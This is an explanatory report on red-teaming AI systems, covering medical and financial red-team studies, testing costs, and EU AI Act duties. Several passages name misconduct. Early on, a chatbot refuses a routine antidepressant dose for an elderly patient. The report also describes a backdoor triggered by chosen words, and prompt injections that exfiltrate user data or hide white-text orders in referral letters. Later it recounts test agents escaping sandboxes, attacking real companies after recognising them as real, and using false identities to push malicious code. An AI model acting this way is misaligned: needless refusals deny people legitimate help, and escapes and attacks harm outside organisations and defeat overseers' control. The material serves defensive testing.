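A builder that buys a fine-tuned model must also consider that the seller may have hidden harmful behaviour in it. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with three chosen words. The model gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2% of harmful requests without those words, a rate that might pass an audit, and to 63.3% of requests with them. The buyer should ask for the training data as well as the test results.

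### Harms that clinicians notice

Specialised products also need tests that the original developer may never have run. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise with 80 participants, including clinicians, students and engineers. The participants wrote 376 prompts that a doctor might use at work. Reviewers with medical training then judged the answers from four versions of ChatGPT for safety, privacy, accuracy and bias.

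The reviewers found 20.1% of the 1,504 answers inappropriate, and about half of those contained false statements. Some of the failures would be hard to spot without medical knowledge or careful checking:

- **A wrong date.** Asked for the due date of a patient whose last period began on September 1, the model counted forward to November 30. The usual method gives June 8.
- **A breach of privacy.** A doctor asked for a letter telling a patient about a brain cancer diagnosis, to be left in the lobby of the patient's workplace. The model wrote it, lab results included.
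- **Unequal care.** When testers changed only the patient's race, the plan after a fall included pain relief for a White patient but not for a Black one.
- **A needless refusal.** The model declined to give a dose of a common antidepressant for a 92-year-old.

The participants were trying to cause failures, so the 20.1% doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use. It is also out of date, since the newest version they tested was GPT-4o. The differences between versions are more useful to a builder. All four versions answered 198 of the prompts acceptably and all four failed on 12, so the result depended on the version for the other 166. GPT-3.5 gave acceptable answers to 81 prompts on which at least one newer version failed. Chance explains some of this, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked again, but a hospital shouldn't assume that an upgrade preserves everything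 that worked before.

A model can perform well on clinical tasks and still have weak safeguards. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* compares models on diagnosis, analysis of medical records and resistance to requests for disinformation. DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o did best on the clinical tasks, but every model had substantial weaknesses in its safeguards.

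### What general filters missed in finance

A bank's chatbot can break the law by answering an innocent question, such as "Should I buy this stock today?", in a way that would be harmless elsewhere. In some settings, only a firm with the right permissions may answer that question, and its advice has to suit the client.

*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 risk categories for investment firms and their technology suppliers. Some, such as discrimination, offensive language and jailbreaks, appear on most general lists. Others are specific to the business, including market abuse, leaks of confidential information and recommendations that favour one broker or investment. Two categories are left open for risks specific to local laws and to the particular product.

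The researchers, most of them at the financial data company Bloomberg, then tested whether general-purpose filters could detect these risks. They used 5,898 unsafe inputs from four red-team exercises on financial question-answering systems. With their normal settings, four widely used filters caught between 7% and 22% of these inputs.

| Category of unsafe input | Share caught by the weakest and strongest filter |
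|---|---|
| Confidential disclosure | 1–14% |
| Partial advice or help with transactions | 0–32% |
| Financial misconduct | 16–43% |
| Personal information | 0–41% |
| Off-topic requests | 6–13% |
| Violence, weapons, drugs, self-harm and similar subjects | 23–46% |

The last row is the most surprising, because the developers had designed the filters for those subjects. The filters had scored well on their own test sets, but real users of a financial product phrase things differently.

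Gehrmann and colleagues tried giving the filters descriptions of the financial risks. The best result rose to 35%, but that filter also flagged 32.8% of 649 ordinary business questions, which would make it useless at work. Even a much lower rate of false alarms can be too high when malicious queries are rare, for the same reason given for the classifier for abusive images.

An input that a filter misses doesn't always lead to harm. The systems often responded acceptably to a bad request, and 772 of the 7,340 answers that the researchers collected were unsafe. But the filters did even worse on the unsafe answers, catching at most 12% with their normal settings. The filters in the study are older than today's, so a bank could reasonably expect better results from a new one, but it would need to test the filter on financial questions to find out.

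### Testing the product as well as the model

Microsoft's red team sorts what it tests into "models" and "systems", where a system is a model connected to other software. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a weakness in the model may not matter in the finished product, and that testing the model alone will miss weaknesses in the rest of the product.

In one operation, the testers wrote prompt injections in a less common language to learn the names of a product's internal functions. They then used hidden instructions to make the model write a program that called those functions and sent out users' private data. No one could have judged how serious the problem was from any single reply by the model.

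Another operation found a weakness that could be exploited without tricking the model. A video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could have reached parts of the company's internal network by uploading a specially made file. The fix was to update FFmpeg and isolate it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude from this work that builders should assume a language model given untrusted material may produce any output and reveal any private information it can read. If they are right, better instructions can reduce the risk, but only limits on the model's data and permissions can contain it.

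Wang and colleagues call for product safety rules that would state what each product must not do and how a tester would recognise a violation. Before anyone designs a system, Majumdar and colleagues would ask everyone involved to agree on what it must never do.

Red-teamers should also test each safeguard separately. Suppose a product's instructions and its filter each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks will get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% will, and the second safeguard adds nothing. Testing only the complete product gives the combined figure but doesn't show how much each safeguard contributes, so the builder wouldn't know what it could safely change.

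### A hospital booking assistant

Suppose a hospital connects a general model, without fine-tuning it, to its appointment system. Patients chat with the model on the hospital's website. It can read the clinic calendar, patients' contact details and their referral letters. It can also book, move and cancel appointments and send text messages. The hospital has told it to discuss only appointments.

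The red team starts by listing what the assistant's permissions would let it do if it ignored every instruction. For example, it could cancel a whole day of surgery or text every patient a false phone number. The safest design gives each conversation access only to the logged-in patient's appointments and enforces this limit in the appointment system itself. Testers should then try to reach another patient's booking by calling the system's functions directly, because a limit that exists only in the model's instructions would not block those calls.

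**Prompt injection.** A patient could upload a referral letter with a line of white text telling the assistant to cancel the next morning's first appointment and give that patient the slot. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* notes that hidden instructions can also arrive through plug-ins and retrieved documents without the user's knowledge. The testers should plant instructions in every field and file that the assistant reads. They can then check the calendar to see whether anyone else's appointment has changed, which would mean the attack succeeded.

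To test whether the assistant reveals private data, a tester plays someone who gives a former partner's name and date of birth and asks when "my" appointment is. Even the name of the clinic could reveal a pregnancy or cancer. The testers should also ask whether the assistant needs the referral letters. If it needs only the name of the clinic and the urgency, the hospital can supply those two facts without giving it access to the letters.

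A model that books medical appointments must be tested for wrong advice in ordinary use. A patient who wants to move an appointment might mention chest pain, or ask whether to stop taking blood thinners before a procedure. If the model responds to chest pain by offering a slot in three weeks, the patient could die. Clinicians need to write these tests and decide what counts as a good answer, such as telling the patient to call an ambulance or passing the question to a nurse.

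Testers should check whether people can use a hospital's booking assistant for unrelated tasks, such as doing homework at the hospital's expense or writing a scam email in the hospital's style. They should try both plain requests and jailbreaks. They should also check that the restriction isn't too strict, because a filter that blocks everything except bookings might block a patient's message about chest pain.

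These tests need a security specialist to check the permissions and hidden instructions, a clinician to check the advice, and people who write as the hospital's patients do, with spelling mistakes and in the languages those patients speak. Some of the tests can use the automated attack tools built for frontier models, but those tools won't identify which clinic names are sensitive.

### Keeping a general model on topic

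The simplest way to restrict a model is to tell it what to discuss. A builder can also add a filter that checks each request, each answer or both. Checking answers has an advantage over checking requests because an attacker can disguise a request but usually wants a readable answer. All these measures can fail against a new attack, and the results from finance suggest that general filters are poor at recognising off-topic requests.

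Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, propose a mathematical guarantee. Like the certificates for image classifiers, it does not depend on which attacks the testers happened to try. Their method uses a general model, *L*, and a small guide model, *G*, which has learned only from text in the permitted field and never sees the user's request:

1. *L* writes a response, *y*, to the request, *x*. The response has *N* tokens, which are words or parts of words.
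2. The system compares *L*(*y*|*x*), the probability that *L* gave to this response, with *G*(*y*), the probability that *G* gives to the same text.
3. It releases the response if log₂(*L*(*y*|*x*)/*G*(*y*)) ≤ *kN*. The builder chooses *k*, and a lower value is stricter.
4. Otherwise it tries again. After *T* failed attempts, it declines to answer.

If *M* is the whole system, then for every possible request:

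*M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ × *T* × *G*(*y*)

The system releases *y* only if *L*(*y*|*x*) is no more than 2ᵏᴺ × *G*(*y*), so the probability of producing *y* in one attempt cannot exceed 2ᵏᴺ × *G*(*y*). With *T* attempts, the probability is at most *T* times this bound. The bound does not depend on *x*, so an attacker cannot raise it by changing *x*.

For example, with a response of 20 tokens, *k* = 3 and one attempt, 2ᵏᴺ is about 10¹⁸. If the response is about tax fraud, a medical guide model might give each token a probability of 0.01. *G*(*y*) is then 10⁻⁴⁰, and the bound is about 10⁻²². If the response is about asthma and the guide gives each token a probability of 0.2, the bound is above 1, so it places no limit on the response.

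In a medical test, Emde and colleagues combined a Llama 3 model with a guide model about a fortieth of its size. They limited the probability of each off-topic response in their sample to at most 10⁻⁵, whatever the request. The system then rejected 15% of good medical responses, and its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the score fell to 47.7%.

The guarantee bounds the probability of each response separately, so it may not rule out a high total probability of forbidden responses. If there are 10¹² ways to word a scam email and each has a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds add up to 100, which is no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate the total for all forbidden responses.

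One example is a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year, for which the suggested bound is about 10⁻⁹. The service would handle about 315 million requests a year, so any particular off-topic response would appear about once every three years at most. But the bound applies to each response separately, so a thousand different off-topic responses could together appear about 300 times a year without breaking the guarantee.

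Other limits matter more to the hospital. The guide doesn't take the question as input, so it might let a tax assistant answer "Once a year" to someone who asks how often to shower. It also may not distinguish a correct medical statement from its opposite, since both use the same vocabulary. The certificate covers only text, so a command to cancel the wrong patient's appointment would look on topic. Domain certification could therefore make the hospital's off-topic tests less important, but not its tests for wrong advice or prompt injection.

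### Must the hospital test for weapons and cyberattack?

A hospital might object that it should not have to test whether its booking assistant can help build a biological weapon. The developer has already spent months studying this risk with experts the hospital could not hire. Someone who wants such help can also go straight to the general model, so the booking assistant adds little danger. Bullwinkel and colleagues support part of this argument. They advise red teams to start from what a system can do and where people will use it, and accept that a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of weapons may not need tests for weapons risks.

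The objection is right about tests of ability. Repeating them would cost a great deal and tell the hospital nothing new, as long as the model hasn't changed. But the developer's conclusion that the model is safe to release also depends on its safeguards, and the hospital may have removed some of them without noticing. It should check three things, whichever company the law holds responsible:

- **Filters.** Some of the developer's protections may run outside the model, in its own applications. The hospital needs to know whether they also cover requests that arrive through its website.
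- **Access.** If the developer offers the model with looser safeguards to vetted customers, a public website built on that version would give everyone the same access.
- **Identity.** A developer may ban people who repeatedly ask for dangerous help. If every request reaches the developer from the hospital's single account, it can't tell one patient from another, and the hospital has to watch for abuse itself.

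Testers would find a large failure in any of these by sending a few hundred harmful requests through the finished product and comparing the results with those the developer published. They don't need a weapons expert, because they only have to check whether the product refuses.

Cyberattack also needs more attention than weapons, because an attacker who takes control of the assistant might use its coding skill against the hospital's own network. If the assistant can run programs or reach other internal systems, the red team should test for this even if the model came straight from its developer.

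A short test is no longer justified if the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own letters. The hospital then has to repeat the refusal tests in every area, including weapons, and the experiments by Qi and colleagues suggest that malware and fraud need especially thorough testing.

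## What people, time and money does each kind of testing take?

The hospital with the booking assistant needs a few specialists for a few weeks, while a frontier developer may need hundreds of people. Both exercises are hard to price. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's communications regulator, found that no company published the full cost of a red-team exercise. Companies disclose some details, such as the number of testers, and outsiders have to estimate the rest.

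### What companies have disclosed

OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o come from OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, and Ofcom collected the others.

| Exercise | Testers | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 2 | 350, about 20 of them on an internal team | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 50 field experts | 10–40 hours each, over six months | About $100 an hour |
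| OpenAI, GPT-4o | More than 100 outsiders, who spoke 45 languages | Several months | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, early models | 324 crowdworkers | Eight months | $15–20 an hour |
| Google, typical exercise | Not disclosed | Six weeks to three months | Not disclosed |

The GPT-4 experts worked between 500 and 2,000 hours in total, so OpenAI would have paid them between $50,000 and $200,000. That excludes the pay of employees who planned the exercise, read the results and fixed the problems. Anthropic's crowdworkers cost at most a fifth as much per hour. They could recognise an insulting reply, but few could have judged whether instructions for making a toxin would work.

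All these exercises date from 2024 or earlier, before developers had to test agents that can work for hours with software tools. Testing a frontier model now probably takes more people, time and money than these exercises did.

Headcount is also a poor measure of skill. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people involved in red-teaming in China, including company staff, outside contractors and university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience, and the most experienced had four years. The researchers recruited participants through social networks and personal referrals, so the sample may not represent the profession.

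### An estimate for one harm

Ofcom has published a more complete estimate for a hypothetical case. A social media company wants to add a chatbot to a service used mainly by children, and needs to know whether the chatbot will produce content that promotes eating disorders. The team writes prompts, uses a language model to expand the set to 10,000, and measures how often the chatbot produces harmful text or images.

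Ofcom estimates that this would take 12 people 143 person-days. Planning takes 43 of those person-days, running the attacks takes 55, and analysing and reporting the results takes 45. If each stage starts when the previous one ends, the exercise lasts 38 working days, or between seven and eight weeks. At the rate OpenAI paid its GPT-4 testers, the labour would cost about $114,000.

The estimate excludes the cost of fixing the chatbot. It also excludes computing costs, because Ofcom expects most services to already have the necessary equipment, which is at least four high-end chips.

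A general-purpose model needs tests for many harms. If each of the 16 policy areas in Anthropic's tests took 143 person-days, the total would be 2,288, or more than ten years' work for one person. The real figure should be lower, because a team can reuse its software and gets faster with practice. But the 33 days that Ofcom allots to a specialist in the harm are harder to cut, because an expert on eating disorders can't take over the tests on chemical weapons.

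A small company can have one person test a handful of harms. It can also pay for results instead of time. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, offered outside hackers a reward for each forbidden image they got from its AI features, starting with a list of about 100 descriptions. Many of the hackers knew little about AI but got past the filters through creativity and persistence. Paying for results works when anyone can recognise a success, but it would work less well for medical advice, where a hacker might not notice the most dangerous answer.

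### Days instead of weeks

Even well-funded testers cannot always get enough time with an unreleased model. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers had only days to study a frontier model before release, down from weeks. Several testers often shared one connection to the model, with a cap on usage.

At 60 requests a minute, the 3.36 million tests for the general assistant in the earlier example would take 39 days of continuous running. In five days, a tester could complete 432,000 tests, enough to bound each combination's failure rate at about 0.5% instead of 0.06%. Tests of agents take much longer because one task can require hundreds of requests.

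The depth of testers' access matters as much as the amount. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI provided helpful-only versions of its models, prototypes of its safeguards and its internal policy on such misuse. The testers could also switch off individual protections to examine the others. OpenAI had to do custom engineering to allow this, so thorough outside testing takes the developer's time as well as the tester's.

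Test materials are also becoming more expensive. Frontier models now score so highly on many cybersecurity benchmarks that the results no longer show which model is better. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing began.

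Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short deadlines and limited access to the voluntary nature of the arrangement. Companies choose to let outsiders test unreleased models, so testers have to "stay on their good side". A tester who depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish a harsh finding, and a larger budget would not remove that pressure.

### Why agents need contained test environments

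A tumour classifier that fails a test only returns a wrong answer, but an agent can act on other computers. To measure an agent's hacking ability, testers tell it to attack a target, often with its usual safeguards off. If the agent can reach the internet, it may attack a real organisation. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all disclosed that this had happened.

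OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded after its agents broke out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing that the monitored models use, and OpenAI says the wider security work brought "great cost and delays".

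These changes were not enough. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported another escape in September. The following month, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had moved training and evaluation into offline environments and used its strongest models to attack them. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. An AI attacker can search for such weaknesses far longer than a human team, but it also needs containment because its task is to find ways to escape.

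Anthropic's incidents had a different cause. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of those runs had led to unauthorised access at three organisations.

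- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognising that the system was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so that it was available. The model had considered whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was not.
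- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It is now expanding its monitoring and checking its suppliers more rigorously.

About one run in 23,500 led to an intrusion. Someone who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six intrusions, so spot checks are a poor substitute for monitoring every run.

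The UK institute had allowed internet access on purpose. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and knows of no resulting harm. One agent used false identities to try to persuade a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. The institute had not told the agents to avoid such tactics, and the tasks were almost impossible, which may have pushed them towards unusual methods. It now plans to require a reason for any internet access, watch tests as they run and block forbidden actions immediately.

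An agent may behave differently in a sealed environment, where the websites and companies around it are imitations. Testers therefore have to build convincing copies, which takes more engineering. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should also take place during training, because a misaligned model could do harm before its release. That would help with the short deadlines, but developers would have to give outsiders access for much longer.

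### Where specialised models are cheap to test

A classifier needs none of this containment, although its testers may still need a secure computer to protect patients' records. Testing a classifier can also take little computing time. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for randomised smoothing, certifying 1,000 images would take about 31 hours.

Testing a model built for a narrow task can still be expensive. Testers can sometimes reuse an existing attack, but if they have to train a new one against the model, as with KataGo, they need far more computing power.

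Labour figures are harder to find, partly because researchers who study red-teaming focus on chatbots and image generators. Ren and colleagues excluded two people who tested AI systems in textile factories, because poor-quality cloth did not count as a harm to users.

Field expertise is often the scarcest resource, because training a radiologist or a virologist takes far longer than renting more chips. Software can make thousands of altered scans, but somebody still has to establish which patients were ill. Language and local knowledge can be just as hard to replace. When the safety company ActiveFence tested several language models, experts wrote more than 20,000 prompts in seven languages, including Bengali hate speech that used local political terms. Experts also tire, and one person told Ofcom that red-teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing material.

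Testing general models requires many kinds of expert, so even the largest companies look for outside help. In July 2026, Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance, which funds 18 university laboratories on six continents and is recruiting specialists to join its tests. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that finding some of the most serious failures requires knowledge of a field, language or region that no internal team can fully supply.

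Microsoft's gifts to university laboratories are modest. NYU's Alignment Research Group received $25,000 (NYU, 2026), as did a laboratory at the University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026). At $100 an hour, that would pay for about 31 working days, slightly less than Ofcom's allowance for one harm specialist in one exercise. Microsoft attaches no conditions, so the laboratories can spend the money on research that has no commercial sponsor, but $25,000 would not cover a full test of a frontier model.

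### Who pays when the model is free?

A company that sells a model can pass the cost of testing on to its customers, but a university group that gives away a DNA model or an X-ray classifier has no sales revenue to cover it. The group's research grant may also end soon after publication.

In some ways, open models are easier for outsiders to examine. Testers can download a full copy, attack it without a usage cap and publish the results without fear of losing access. But they have to supply their own computing power, and Ofcom notes that costs can rise tenfold or more if a model needs several computers to run.

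Users of a free model also have a reason to leave testing to someone else. Suppose ten hospitals want to use the same classifier, and a thorough test costs $60,000. They could split the cost at $6,000 each, but if one hospital pays for the test and publishes the results, the other nine benefit without paying, so each may wait for another to begin. A health ministry or professional body could solve this by paying for a common test. Each hospital would still need a smaller test of its own, because its scanners and patients differ from those elsewhere.

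Anyone can also fine-tune an open model and release it under a new name, and each new version needs its own tests. Ofcom suggests that websites that host models could test them or restrict access to the riskiest, but a large host would have to choose which of its many models to test.

### Ready-made tests or an adaptable framework?

Free software can reduce the cost of testing if it suits the threat model. Of the 23 resources in CSET's survey, five cannot run tests but help in other ways, such as generating prompts. The rest range from ready-made collections of attacks, such as Garak, to adaptable frameworks, such as Inspect, which require a team to supply the data and write much of the code.

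A team without programmers may have to choose a tool with a graphical interface and accept its built-in threat model. The hospital's staff could use such a tool to run a ready-made collection of jailbreaks, but no standard collection would show whether the booking assistant reveals another patient's appointment. They would need a programmer and a framework to test that, so wages can be substantial even when the software is free.

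The tools also save labour by automating scoring, which can make the results less reliable. More than half of those that run tests use an AI model to score the answers, and CSET found none that explicitly provided for human scoring. It also found no discussion of the automated scores' reliability in the tools' documentation. A team can check that reliability cheaply by having an expert score a few hundred answers without seeing the AI model's verdicts. For this, the team needs a tool that saves the full exchanges, because the expert can't check the scoring from a percentage alone.

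Many ready-made tools have no active developer, so a team should check whether anyone still maintains a tool before choosing it. Some tools also send data to an outside service, which could rule them out for private data such as patients' scans.

### Two illustrative test plans

The two plans below are hypothetical examples, not recommended minimums. One is for a developer preparing to release a frontier assistant that can use software tools. The other is for a hospital group that wants to use a classifier to detect one lung disease on chest X-rays.

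| | Frontier assistant | Chest X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 4 AI red-teamers, 10 technologists, 16 field specialists, 7 language specialists, 3 containment engineers | 2 radiologists, 1 engineer skilled in evasion attacks, 1 statistician, 1 data-security specialist |
| Access | Protected and helpful-only versions; reserved computing; a way to switch off each safeguard separately | A full copy of the model; details of its training data; 4,000 scans that its developer has never used |
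| Test environment | Offline, with live monitoring and staff who can stop a run | A secure hospital computer |
| Duration | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Labour | About 1,600 person-days | 95 person-days |
| Methods | Elicitation; expert and automated jailbreaks; prompt injection; long agent tasks; checks for needless refusals | Error rates for each patient group and scanner; evasion; planted backdoors in a test copy; membership inference |
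| Stopping rule | Two weeks in a row bring no new kind of severe failure, and the fixes for earlier ones survive new attacks | The team has scored every scan and used up a computing budget for attacks that it set in advance |

The assistant's total includes 33 days for each field specialist, as in Ofcom's estimate, 10 days for each language specialist and the full 12 weeks for everyone else. At $100 an hour, labour would cost about $1.3 million for the assistant and $76,000 for the classifier, although radiologists and weapons specialists may charge much more. Including computing costs would increase the difference between the two.

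The radiologists spend most of their time establishing the correct answers. The 4,000 scans come from five groups of patients, each with 400 scans that show the disease and 400 that do not. If both radiologists spend two minutes on every scan, together they need 267 hours, or about 33 of their 40 planned days. If the classifier finds 90% of cases in a group, the margin of error with 400 diseased scans is about three percentage points. With only 100, it would be about six, which could hide a serious difference between groups.

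Finding the scans may be harder than reading them. If one patient in 100 has the disease, a hospital has to search about 40,000 records to find 400 cases, and it may not have that many patients from a small minority group. It would then have to pool records with other hospitals or accept a less certain result for that group.

The classifier's stopping rule is simple because the team can fix the number of scans before testing starts, which also prevents the team from stopping early when the results happen to look good. For the assistant, nobody knows in advance how many attacks are enough, so the rule depends on whether testers are still finding new failures. Two weeks without a new severe failure could mean that few remain, or that the testers are tired and short of ideas. Bringing in new testers for those two weeks would make the second explanation less likely. If the team is still finding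 severe failures when the 12 weeks end, the developer should postpone the release or remove the abilities involved.

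## What do laws and standards require for each kind of model?

Lawmakers can decide which AI to regulate by a model's capabilities, often judged by the computation used to train it, or by its use. The EU's AI Act does both. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Testing duties therefore apply to a frontier model before anyone has chosen a use for it, and to a tumour classifier because hospitals use it to diagnose patients.

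### When must a general-purpose model face adversarial testing?

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Systemic risks come specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory text (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), adds that providers should do this particularly before a model first goes on the market. Providers of other general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties but are not required by the Act to carry out this evaluation.

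According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement and August 2027 as the deadline for older models.

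Article 55 does not specify who should attack a model or for how long. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Meta said it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, makes clear that codes of practice carry no "presumption of conformity", so regulators do not have to assume that a company following the Code has obeyed the law. CSET had expected signatories to gain this presumption. A provider can still rely on the Code as evidence, but only an official standard would give it the presumption. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

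### What the Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code lists four risks that every signatory has to assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm**, including making such weapons easier for more people to obtain.
- **Loss of control**, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks.
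- **Harmful manipulation** of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and include open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour. Under the Code, red-teaming is one of several ways to measure a risk. But if a company's case for releasing a model depends on its safeguards, it must test those safeguards under attack, for example with jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. Its testers must also be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model.

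The Code is unusually specific about resources. Evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. A member might show this expertise with a relevant PhD, a widely used test they designed, or three years' work in the field. Teams should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version, and to internal data where a test requires it. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods.

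That is far longer than the few days some outside testers had in 2026. Four weeks of continuous testing at 60 requests a minute would allow about 2.4 million tests of the general assistant in the earlier example. If the assistant passed them all, the upper bound on each combination's failure rate would be about 0.08%, compared with 0.5% after five days.

Signatories must normally bring in outside evaluators as well as testing the model themselves. These evaluators can't depend on the company financially, so a firm that earned most of its income from one developer would probably not qualify. A company that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator can go ahead without one if it allows for the extra uncertainty. After release, the company must give some independent evaluators free access, must not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and can usually delay publication of their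 findings by at most 30 business days. These terms partly address the complaint that testers have to avoid displeasing the company.

A company can also skip outside evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe" to a reference model. The reference must have been through the Code's full process or have been on the market before the Code appeared, with no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must meet three conditions:

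1. It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. It scores no higher than the reference on short tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from increases too small to matter.
3. It has no known differences that would materially raise the risk.

The exemption leaves scarce experts free to test models with new capabilities. The word "known" weakens it, because fine-tuning can damage a model's refusals without raising its capability scores, and a company that hasn't red-teamed the new version may not know about the damage.

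### Will the threshold catch too many models?

The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, although the law is meant to cover risks specific to the most capable ones. They suggested raising the threshold, giving providers a quick way to contest it, or using measures other than computation. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but in the version in force on 27 July 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵.

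Raising the threshold would solve only part of the problem, because developers also learn to train models more efficiently. If efficiency doubled every year, an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 6 × 10²³ four years later. A fixed threshold can therefore cover models that have fallen behind the frontier while missing efficient models at or near it. Computation is still useful as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

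### Specialised systems in high-risk uses

The duties for specialised systems depend mainly on how the systems are used. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses such as screening job applicants and scoring exams, and Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and their instructions must state how accurate the systems are. Where appropriate, providers must also protect these systems against data poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality.

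These attacks are much the same as those in NIST's taxonomy, but Article 15 does not mention adversarial testing. Another article requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures they have set in advance. A provider can hardly show that a classifier resists evasion without trying to evade it, but it can choose a weak attack and report a flattering result. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55.

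Technical standards could define what is "appropriate", but most are late. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Partly because of these delays, the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only postponed the problem.

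Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. For example, a company that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling new copies of the same design without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. The exemption spares companies from recertifying old products, but attackers can improve their methods while the product stays the same. The exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid major redesigns, even those that would make a product safer.

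### A ban that also covers small image generators

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies regardless of model size. It covers systems built for this purpose and those that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material because their providers have not taken reasonable precautions. Providers must consider foreseeable ways around their safeguards, so even the maker of a small photo-editing tool has a strong reason to red-team it.

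A tester who succeeds in one of these categories could create illegal material. The amendments therefore say that the ban on child abuse material should not prevent red-teaming to check compliance, where national law provides a defence. A company with testers in several countries has to check the criminal law in each.

### Who is responsible for a modified model?

A company that adapts someone else's AI can legally become its provider. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, explains that this happens when a business puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one or puts another system to a high-risk use. A firm that repurposes a general chatbot to rank job applicants therefore takes on the Article 15 duties. The original provider must generally give the firm the information it needs, and the 2026 amendments added fines for failing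 to do so.

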